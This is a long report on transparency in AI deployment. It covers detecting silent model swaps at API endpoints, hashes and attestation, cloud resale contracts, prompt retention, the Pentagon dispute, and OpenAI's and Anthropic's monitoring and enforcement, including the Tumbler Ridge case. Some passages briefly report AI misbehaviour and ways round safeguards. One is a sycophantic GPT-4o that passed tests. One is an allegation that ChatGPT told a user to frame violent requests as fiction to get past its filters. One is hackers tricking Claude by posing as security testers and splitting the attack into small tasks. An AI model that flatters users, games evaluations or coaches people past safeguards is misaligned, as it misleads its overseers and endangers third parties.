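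They first tried the method on nine small open models they had deliberately altered. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only the answers reached 0.61 at the same cost. They then watched 53 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one company) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI confirmed one of these in its changelog, which shows that on January 29 it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Two others may have been similar replacements, and nobody has confirmed the rest.

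*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives a better idea of where changes happen. Using the probabilities that some services return with their answers, the researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, the hosts Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

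Although no developer on the scorecard offers proof, the OpenAI result suggests that the snapshots OpenAI sold through its API stayed fixed, at least those the researchers could monitor. The result does not apply to ChatGPT, where the sycophantic update appeared.

These methods can't show on their own that the model being served is the one that was tested. They detect changes since the first measurement, but the system may already have differed from the tested model by then. They also can't distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip. A host that recognized the test prompts could keep answering them consistently while changing its answers to everything else. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that many honest hosts also cause confusion by adjusting the temperature or adding a default system prompt without documenting it. Where the original weights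 are public, a tester can run them and compare the answers directly, but she can't do this with Claude or GPT.

### Hashes and attestation

A developer could remove much of the doubt about which model it is serving by using a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a different one. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so even a company with a secret model could publish the tested model's hash in its system card and report the served model's hash with each answer. If the two matched, the customer would know that the company was claiming to serve exactly the model it had tested.

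Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash today can call the same version next year. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies and argue that the obstacle is therefore not mainly technical. Their argument is persuasive for a single packaged model but less so for a product such as ChatGPT, where the company would also have to hash the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules, and would get a new hash every time it changed any of them.

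A hash also depends on trust, because the company that reports it could be running a different model. Attestation is meant to fix this by running the model inside secure hardware, which computes the hash of the weights at startup and signs it with its own key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware also signs a statement linking the model, the system prompt and the user's input to the resulting answer, and a customer can check the signature herself.

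*AEX* (2026) proposes that companies sign each API request together with its answer. The signature would show that nobody had altered the answer on the way to the customer, which is useful when it passes through a reseller. It would not show which weights produced the answer or rule out a hidden prompt.

Other methods check only some of the answers, which saves computation because a mathematical proof of a single answer can take minutes even for a fairly small model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of its model in advance and records about a kilobyte of intermediate results for each token. An auditor then tests randomly chosen requests against the published hash.

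All of these schemes need the company's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services and found ten cryptographic or hardware methods for protecting customers against the provider, none of which customers could adopt on their own. It also compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires companies to let customers verify which model handled a request. Companies therefore have little reason to take on the expense.

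### Deciding which changes to report

Even with perfect hashes, customers would learn only that something had changed. Most changes are trivial, and customers would soon stop reading notices if they received one for every change. Existing rules tend to require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but rarely define either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

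A capability trigger would require the company to repeat its full safety evaluation when a model's scores on a set of benchmarks moved past a threshold, when the model began refusing noticeably more or fewer requests on a fixed safety test, or when it gained a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the company to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted measurably. A component trigger would require the company to publicly log any change to a system prompt, filter, routing rule, tool or similar part within a set period, whatever the change's effect.

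The component trigger looks the most practical, because a company knows when it has edited a prompt and doesn't need to agree with a regulator about thresholds. This trigger would have covered the instruction that made Claude Code worse. The capability trigger could delay safety fixes. Fable 5's new filter blocked more requests, and companies might hesitate to add such filters quickly if each one required a full evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall leave the exact thresholds open and expect companies to resist the cost.

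A more basic objection is that if a fixed set of tests decides whether a company has to report a change, the company has an incentive to keep its results on those tests steady while letting the model's other behavior change. Changing the tests regularly, or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Tests can also miss problems when a company isn't gaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI wanted its tests to catch bad behavior, but the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed them.

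## Distribution deals and who can see the use

Customers who know exactly which model they are using may still not know who can read what they type. That depends largely on the channel they use to reach the model. Developers offer the same model through several channels, and they can observe most of the use in some and none in others. Their contracts with other companies also determine who sets the filters and who can close an account. The public rarely sees these contracts, and much of what it knows about them comes from a government inquiry, a stock market filing and a court case.

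### Who sees what in each channel

A company that runs a model can use filters to screen each request while processing it, but it needs stored requests to investigate someone's behavior over several weeks. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. In the table, a company "sees" prompts if it can store them and have its staff look at them later. The table shows the usual arrangements, and individual contracts differ.

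| Channel | Who sees the prompts | Who sets the filters | Who can cut off a user | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer | The developer | Terms for users, usage policy |
| Developer's own API | The business customer, and the developer unless they have agreed on zero retention | The developer; the customer can add its own | The customer; the developer can cut off the customer itself | Standard terms and list prices, but not negotiated contracts |
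| Resale through a cloud company | The customer and, depending on settings, the cloud company; the developer if its terms require it | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company; the developer's power depends on their contract | The cloud company's standard terms, but not its contract with the developer |
| Another firm's product | That firm, and possibly its supplier | That firm, on top of its supplier's filters | That firm; the supplier can cut off the whole product | The firm's terms for its users, but not its supply contract |
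| Government contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Whatever either side announces |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | The license |

The developer's own app is the simplest case. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it already keeps consumers' conversations for safety purposes, including those on claude.ai. Each person also has an account, so Anthropic can connect requests she makes on different days.

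The developer usually knows which business pays for its API but not who uses that business's product. Snap, for instance, built its chatbot My AI on OpenAI's API. If a teenager misuses My AI, Snap can close her account. OpenAI could block individual requests, but its strongest measure is to cut off Snap, which would disrupt the chatbot for everyone else who uses it.

A model can also reach users through a chain of companies. Suppose a clinic buys its booking assistant from a software firm, which reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. A patient who describes her symptoms to the assistant sends them to the clinic, the software firm, Amazon and possibly Anthropic, although she may know only that the clinic is involved. If somebody uses the assistant for fraud, the clinic may know his name, the software firm may have his messages, and Anthropic may have the most experience recognizing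 fraud committed with Claude. Each of them could miss the fraud unless their contracts require them to share what they know.

### What the FTC found in the cloud partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to answer questions about three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested in an AI developer: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC staff report on the results, covers documents from before October 2024.

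The cloud companies gave the developers money and computing power. In return they got shares or rights to profits, part of the developer's revenue, and a promise that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They also got the right to resell the models, and some built the models into their own products, as Microsoft did with its search engine Bing.

At least one contract effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own API, so the developer could not release a new model on its own service first or offer a substantially better one there. In an internal document, one cloud company described also seeking parity in other areas, including features, terms of service, prices and marketing. Such clauses are meant to protect the reseller's business, but they can also affect safety. A cautious developer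 might want to release a new model first on its own service, where it can monitor its use most closely, and a strict parity clause would prevent that.

The cloud partners also learned about the developers' business. At least one could see how many customers used its partner's own API, and it received weekly revenue trends and updates about customers. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Another arrangement gave a cloud company access to the outputs of its partner's models, which it planned to use to train its own. FTC staff warned that cloud companies might use what they learn to build competing products. So these developers share some usage figures even with a business partner that is also a rival.

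Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on. Besides selling the model, a partner in that position may run it on its own machines, inside its own product and under its own filters. The developer then sees only what their contract entitles it to see.

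Staff had to anonymize or remove confidential business information from the staff report, so many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership, and whole passages are blacked out. A reader can't tell whether the parity clause bound OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the five groups of contract terms in the report covers who looks for misuse, who tells whom about it, or who closes the account. The contracts may still include such terms, since staff were studying competition and had little reason to write about misuse.

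### What Anthropic's prospectus made public

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document a company must publish before it sells shares on a US stock exchange. Securities law required the company to disclose what a buyer of the shares would want to know, including some information about distribution.

The cloud companies have become far more important as sellers since the FTC study. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time of the study, now also resells Claude. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, up from $8 billion in the FTC study. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud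 by April 2036. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both partners and competitors.

According to Anthropic figures reported by Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest accounted for about 25%. But if three marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue, at least one of them supplied 16% or more. The two sets of figures cover slightly different periods, but the most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that Anthropic counts the businesses that buy through a cloud as its customers, not the cloud companies. The customer figures alone don't show how much Anthropic depends on the three marketplaces.

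This is still more than Anthropic had told the public before. According to the filing, 74% of revenue over twelve months came from more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000, and the rest came from about 40 million smaller customers. The filing also includes case-study images for several large customers, among them Walmart, PayPal and Verizon.

In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reviews the 33 documents attached to the filing. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, two office leases and the rules for matching employees' donations. He lists no agreement under which a cloud company resells Claude. US rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends on them substantially. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue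 comes through marketplaces, so an investor could reasonably argue that it does depend on its resale agreements, though perhaps not on any single one.

Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the agreements it filed. The rules let companies redact information that they treat as confidential and that is not material (important to investors). Readers can learn that Google may tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but not what the targets are.

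About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic could therefore lose much of its revenue quickly, yet it has promised its cloud suppliers at least $475 billion. This gives a customer who dislikes being monitored considerable bargaining power.

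### A rule on keeping prompts, and its retreat

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it began requiring that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations. The rule was aimed at organizations that had zero data retention, which Anthropic would not allow for these models.

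Anthropic's retention rule immediately affected Amazon's customers and extended Anthropic's oversight to Bedrock, a platform Amazon owns. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *Data retention* that if a customer has chosen zero retention and calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error. Older Claude models were unaffected, so a bank could keep using last year's model without any stored prompts, but it had to accept 30 days of storage to use the new one.

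Anthropic's reason was that it needed to see patterns of use. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it by people using credentials stolen from business customers. If someone logs in with a hospital's stolen password, their requests appear to come from the hospital, and each one may pass the filters. A provider is unlikely to notice the intruder unless it can compare those requests with what the hospital normally does.

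Many customers understood this and still objected. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the difficulty was greatest in regulated industries. A bank or hospital has duties to the people whose data it holds, so it may not be allowed to let a supplier keep copies, even if the supplier's motives are good.

On September 1, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers and the three cloud companies. The records would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until this arrangement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic temporarily gave up the stored records it had called necessary in June. By late November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026)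 reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

The compromise is sensible, since a company can search records without owning them. But it probably makes a person who spreads his work across accounts at ten businesses harder to find, because no one company holds all ten sets of records.

The original rule probably cost Anthropic some sales. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company discusses Fable's retention problem in the prospectus. He lists it among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, along with customers' dislike of some Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. He doesn't separate the effects of these causes, and revenue still grew by 45% in the quarter.

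Outsiders could follow this episode almost week by week because retention was part of Anthropic's standard terms, which it publishes. If Anthropic had agreed on retention separately with each large customer, outsiders would probably have learned of it late or not at all.

### The Pentagon dispute

Government contracts are normally among the least visible distribution deals. The public learned what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about in 2026 only because the two sides fell out.

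Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure for excluding suppliers it considers a security danger. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The government had used two laws to make the designation. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*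 (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. For most customers, that ability is a safeguard, because a developer that can change filters, retrain a model or close an account can stop some abuse after release. But an army that depends on a model has good reason to worry that its supplier could alter or withdraw it during an operation, and a democratic government can fairly object to a private company deciding what its military may do.

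The argument is too broad because it applies to nearly every closed model. Any developer that trains and updates its models can influence them, whether or not it has asked for limits on their use. If the concern were only technical, the government would have the same complaint about Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic, rather than a competitor, seems to have received the designation because of the dispute over restrictions, and the California court's finding of retaliation fits that reading.

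OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026 and published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the department's new name. OpenAI said its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff.

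The contract was less restrictive than the summary. It allowed the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and it barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where human control was required by law, regulation or the department's own policy, which the department can change. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

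Without those extracts, readers would have had only the summary, which is very different. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing language that its critics could use against it. However, it chose which clauses to publish, and outsiders can't check how the unpublished clauses affect the published ones. OpenAI also probably wouldn't have published any contract language if the quarrel with Anthropic hadn't made people ask about it.

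The public therefore learned which uses the two sides disagreed about and how one company's lawyers had worded the limits, but it learned much less about how anyone would enforce them. A promise not to use a model for surveillance means little if the developer can't see the prompts, and few people can see them on classified networks. OpenAI's plan to involve cleared staff addresses this problem, but the summary omits what those employees may look at and what happens if they object.

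### What a developer gives up with open weights

Releasing a model's weights settles the Pentagon's worry about suppliers, because a user with a copy no longer needs the developer. But the developer also loses oversight, because requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer's computers. It has nothing to log or filter and no account to close. Users can leave out separate filters and train the model further to make it refuse less. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

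Some oversight remains where other companies run the copies. An inference host sees its customers' requests, much as a closed developer does, and it can ban people. But the hosts set their own rules, and a banned user can switch to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

The developer still has the license, a public contract that may forbid certain uses and require users to pass the same rules on. The license works only if users do pass its terms on, and often they don't. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licenses from models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, to the software projects on GitHub that use them. The study covered 1.6 million models and 140,000 projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses and released their work under a permissive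 license.

Most of this is probably carelessness. A programmer picks a familiar license for her project and doesn't check what came with the model. The study also measures missing terms rather than harmful use, and someone set on fraud would ignore the license even if it were attached. But the finding shows that a license is a weak means of enforcement. The next user may never see the rule, and the developer may never find out who that user is. A developer that did find out could sue, but a lawsuit is slower and more expensive than closing an account.

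The lack of oversight is also why some customers choose open models. A hospital that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anybody or trust a supplier's promises about data retention. Open release gives a scammer the same privacy, and how much this adds to the overall risk depends partly on what other tools the scammer could use.

### The case for confidential contracts

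Companies have good reasons to keep parts of these deals secret. A customer may not want rivals to know that it uses AI or how much. The FTC's study supports this concern, since staff considered customer numbers and revenue useful to a competing cloud company. Disclosure can also create security risks. A bank that published exactly which requests its supplier stores, where, and who can open the files would help attackers target them. Military contracts can reveal what a country is able to do and what it is preparing for.

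The most ordinary reason to keep a deal's terms secret is price. FTC staff found that some discounts cloud companies gave AI partners were significantly larger than certain discounts they advertised. Publishing prices could lead customers to pay more. If a developer published its lowest price, every other customer would ask for it, and the developer might stop offering discounts. Published prices can also help competing sellers avoid undercutting one another, because each can see at once when another makes a better offer.

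These arguments are strong for names, prices and technical details, but much weaker for how companies divide responsibility: which one stores prompts and for how long, which one sets the filters, who must report suspected abuse to whom, and who can close an account. Companies could state this once for each channel without identifying customers or revealing prices. AWS already does part of this by publishing how retention works on Bedrock and which models require it.

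An abuser could also use such a statement to choose the channel with the least monitoring. This is a real drawback, though probably a small one. Scammers can already find out which services ban them by trying them, and anyone who can run an open model already knows of a channel that its developer can't monitor. A hospital choosing between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API can't find out by trying them, and without such a statement it would learn which company was monitoring use only after something went wrong.

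## Monitoring of use and enforcement of the rules

A developer that can store and read prompts still has to decide which ones to look at and what to do about them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described parts of this process and published some of its results. But outsiders can't tell from those results how often either company misses a dangerous user or bans a harmless one.

### One conversation, from flag to police

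Suppose a man spends three evenings telling ChatGPT how a former colleague ruined his life. On the fourth, he asks when her office closes and how quickly the police usually reach that area. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes what should happen next.

Software screens the conversation first. OpenAI uses classifiers (models trained to sort text or images into categories), larger reasoning models, blocklists, and a tool that recognizes copies of known files. None of the man's messages is a threat by itself, so the software has to consider the messages from all four evenings together. OpenAI acknowledges that some dangers become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. The company must know how many conversations its software flags each day, but it doesn't give the number in the post.

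If the software flags the man, a trained reviewer reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in his earlier behavior. She can dismiss the case, send it for closer review or find a violation. OpenAI can calculate from the reviewers' decisions what share of its flags are false alarms. That share is probably the most informative number in the process, and OpenAI leaves it out too.

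OpenAI closes a user's account for a serious violation, and may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. It has since announced milder steps. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a blog's summary of an October 30 OpenAI post, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. The October post doesn't give the number of accounts banned or paused.

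The man can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". It doesn't say how many it receives or how many succeed.

Only a small share of cases reach the police. Investigators first assess the risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time. It has published this general rule but not the criteria investigators use. In 2025, OpenAI did not automatically refer suicide threats to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

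After a referral, the police may find out whether the man owns a gun or has threatened the woman before, but OpenAI may never hear about it. So the company knows least about its mistakes in the most serious cases.

### Ten million conversations

When dangerous conversations are rare, even a very good filter flags mostly harmless ones, and people have to review the flags to find the real threats. Suppose Alder, the invented company with six investigators, handles 10 million conversations a week, and 100 of them come from people planning to hurt someone. Its filter flags 99% of the dangerous conversations and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. That amounts to 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right.

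If each flag takes five minutes to read, Alder needs about 840 hours a week to read them all. Its six investigators work a total of 240 hours a week, so if they picked flags at random, they would reach about 28 of the 99 dangerous users. They would probably reach more by starting with the flags with the highest confidence scores, or Alder could hire 15 more people to read every flag.

If Alder hires the investigators, it needs a rule for when they should call the police. Under a strict rule, they call only if the user has named a target, a means and a time. Perhaps 20 of the 99 dangerous users have done that, and so have five harmless ones, such as a novelist working out a plot. Under a looser rule, investigators call whenever they think somebody may soon get hurt. That might cover 80 of the dangerous users and about 100 of the harmless ones, or 1%. The looser rule would lead Alder to report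 60 more dangerous users and about 95 more harmless ones, with no change to the model or the filter.

A real filter would probably do worse than Alder's, and it could have far more conversations to check. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If each of them had one conversation, a filter as good as Alder's would produce about 900,000 false alarms a week, enough to occupy nearly 1,900 full-time reviewers. A company facing that many false alarms has a strong incentive to make its filter flag less, or to let other software dismiss most of the flags, and either way it will miss some dangerous people.

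### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave its account in a letter of February 26 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected her account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the policy, but it did not see "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral to the police.

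O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI judged what was credible or imminent in 2025, but she said it had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This suggests the old rule gave a lot of weight to those details, much like Alder's strict rule. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

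She also disclosed that OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who come back had failed to detect a second account opened by Van Rootselaar. OpenAI found the account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would have been before the shooting. If the more flexible rule was already in force by February, OpenAI had both a rule under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar and a record of her case. O'Leary didn't say whether anyone had rechecked earlier bans. Doing so would have taken reviewers far less time than reading new flags, because most of the false alarms would already have been removed.

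In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman that month. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported 30 more complaints on September 2 from people who had been at the school. British Columbia announced its own suit on September 21 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that by November there were 41 lawsuits and OpenAI had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them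 all. No court had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

| Question | What OpenAI says | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| What did reviewers find in June 2025? | A violation of the usage policy, but no credible and imminent planning | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| Did staff want to call the police? | The letter to Canada does not mention a disagreement | The investigations team recommended it and managers refused |
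| Who made the decision? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had no part in it, and public relations played no role | Lehane or someone under him overruled the team, and Altman approved |
| Would a call have helped? | OpenAI would refer the account today, and Altman has apologized for not doing so | One call could have prevented the killings |
| Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn? | No | Yes |

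OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree on the flag, the human review, the ban and the second account, and they agree that OpenAI did not call the police. They disagree mainly about what the reviewers thought and who made the final decision. The claim that some staff wanted to report Van Rootselaar has support outside the lawsuits. The Next Web (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations and that some had recommended contacting the police. The claim about Lehane has less support. The plaintiffs make it "on information and belief", which means they believe it but don't have direct knowledge. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who said the investigators report to him, called it "absolutely false".

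British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the killings is plausible but hard to prove. The police would have had eight months to act, but OpenAI's files can't show whether they would have found grounds to do so, or whether the effect of any action would have lasted until February.

Michigan Public (2026) reported that the plaintiffs in the April suits also blame the product itself, alleging that the model GPT-4o played a crucial role. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as parts of the conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the article alleged that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources.

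The legal question is whether a company that reads a threat must report it. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT had acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects chatbot conversations as it does books and video games. If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, developers may remain free to decide when to call the police, at least until a legislature passes a law on it. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for Canada-wide rules with clear reporting thresholds for AI companies.

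OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the conversations and asked the court to keep them sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against the company and ordered their release (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She set the release for December 8 (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). Advice on tactics and instructions for making weapons will stay sealed, as the plaintiffs had asked. Corley noted that media coverage had already made many of the messages public, which lends some support to the Mother Jones article.

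The logs will include what the reviewers could have read in June 2025, but not how many similar conversations OpenAI's staff read that month and rightly dismissed. If there were thousands like hers, the decision was much harder than it looks now.

### Counting police referrals and bans

O'Leary had promised Canada to keep working on transparency about police referrals. In October, OpenAI published its first figure for these referrals since the shooting, "over 200" between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what OpenAI left out, including which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, and how the figure compares with earlier quarters. Two hundred referrals is about one for every 4.5 million of OpenAI's 900 million weekly users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users should have been referred, so outsiders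 cannot tell whether that rate is too low.

OpenAI also wrote that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

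If the accusation is true, the referral may well have saved a child. But the case shows why the number of referrals is a poor measure of success. Months later it was still unclear whether OpenAI had reported a would-be killer or a disturbed man who would never have acted. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the investigators also couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged him.

Readers can try to estimate the number of wrongful bans from Anthropic's counts of bans, appeals and reversals. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, nearly 20,000 bans would have been mistakes, compared with the 1,000 Anthropic reversed. The real number could be far lower, because a spammer with a hundred accounts has little reason to appeal. It could also be higher if Anthropic rejected valid appeals. The counts don't cover people Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

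| Published figure | What a reader would need to judge it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: over 200 police referrals, July to September 2026 | Cases reviewed, countries, earlier quarters, what the police found |
| OpenAI: 126,597 child-safety reports, January to June 2026 | Number of separate users, share of reports the police could use |
| Anthropic: 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals, 1,000 reversals | Period, reasons for the bans, accounts reviewed, an independent check on a sample |

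The number of child-safety reports can be higher than the number of offenders. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explained that it may send several reports about one user or one image, and that it also counts follow-up reports. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content, slightly fewer than the number of reports, but this isn't a count of offenders either.

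OpenAI reports suspected child abuse roughly 300 times as often as it refers other users to the police. This is probably partly because US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, while OpenAI denies having any comparable duty to report threats. Child abuse cases are also usually easier to judge, because an image is often illegal on its face, whereas a reviewer who reads a threat has to guess what someone will do next.

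### Threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports on particular groups they caught misusing their models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The people behind it ran a website of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI judged that the campaign had probably reached only small audiences.

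Anthropic has reported more serious cases. In November 2025 it described a hacking campaign against about thirty organizations that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic said the hackers succeeded in a few cases.

These accounts are among the most useful things either company publishes about enforcement. Other companies can look for the same methods, and readers learn what misuse looks like, which they can't learn from a count of bans. But a company can only write about the people it caught, and it chooses which of those cases to publish.

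### Usage reports and rare harms

Companies also publish studies of how people use their models in general. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced an influential method called Clio. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see the groups rather than the conversations. Clio discards any group that is too small, because a description of three people's conversations could identify those people. When Anthropic tried Clio on a million conversations from claude.ai, the largest group was about building websites and apps and made up about 10% of the conversations.

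Clio can also help with enforcement. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that were sending similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, and removed the accounts because the pattern broke the rules even though no single conversation did. The method would also suit the case of the swindler with twenty accounts at Alder. For this kind of safety work, authorized staff can trace a group of conversations back to particular accounts, so the privacy protection is weaker than in the published studies.

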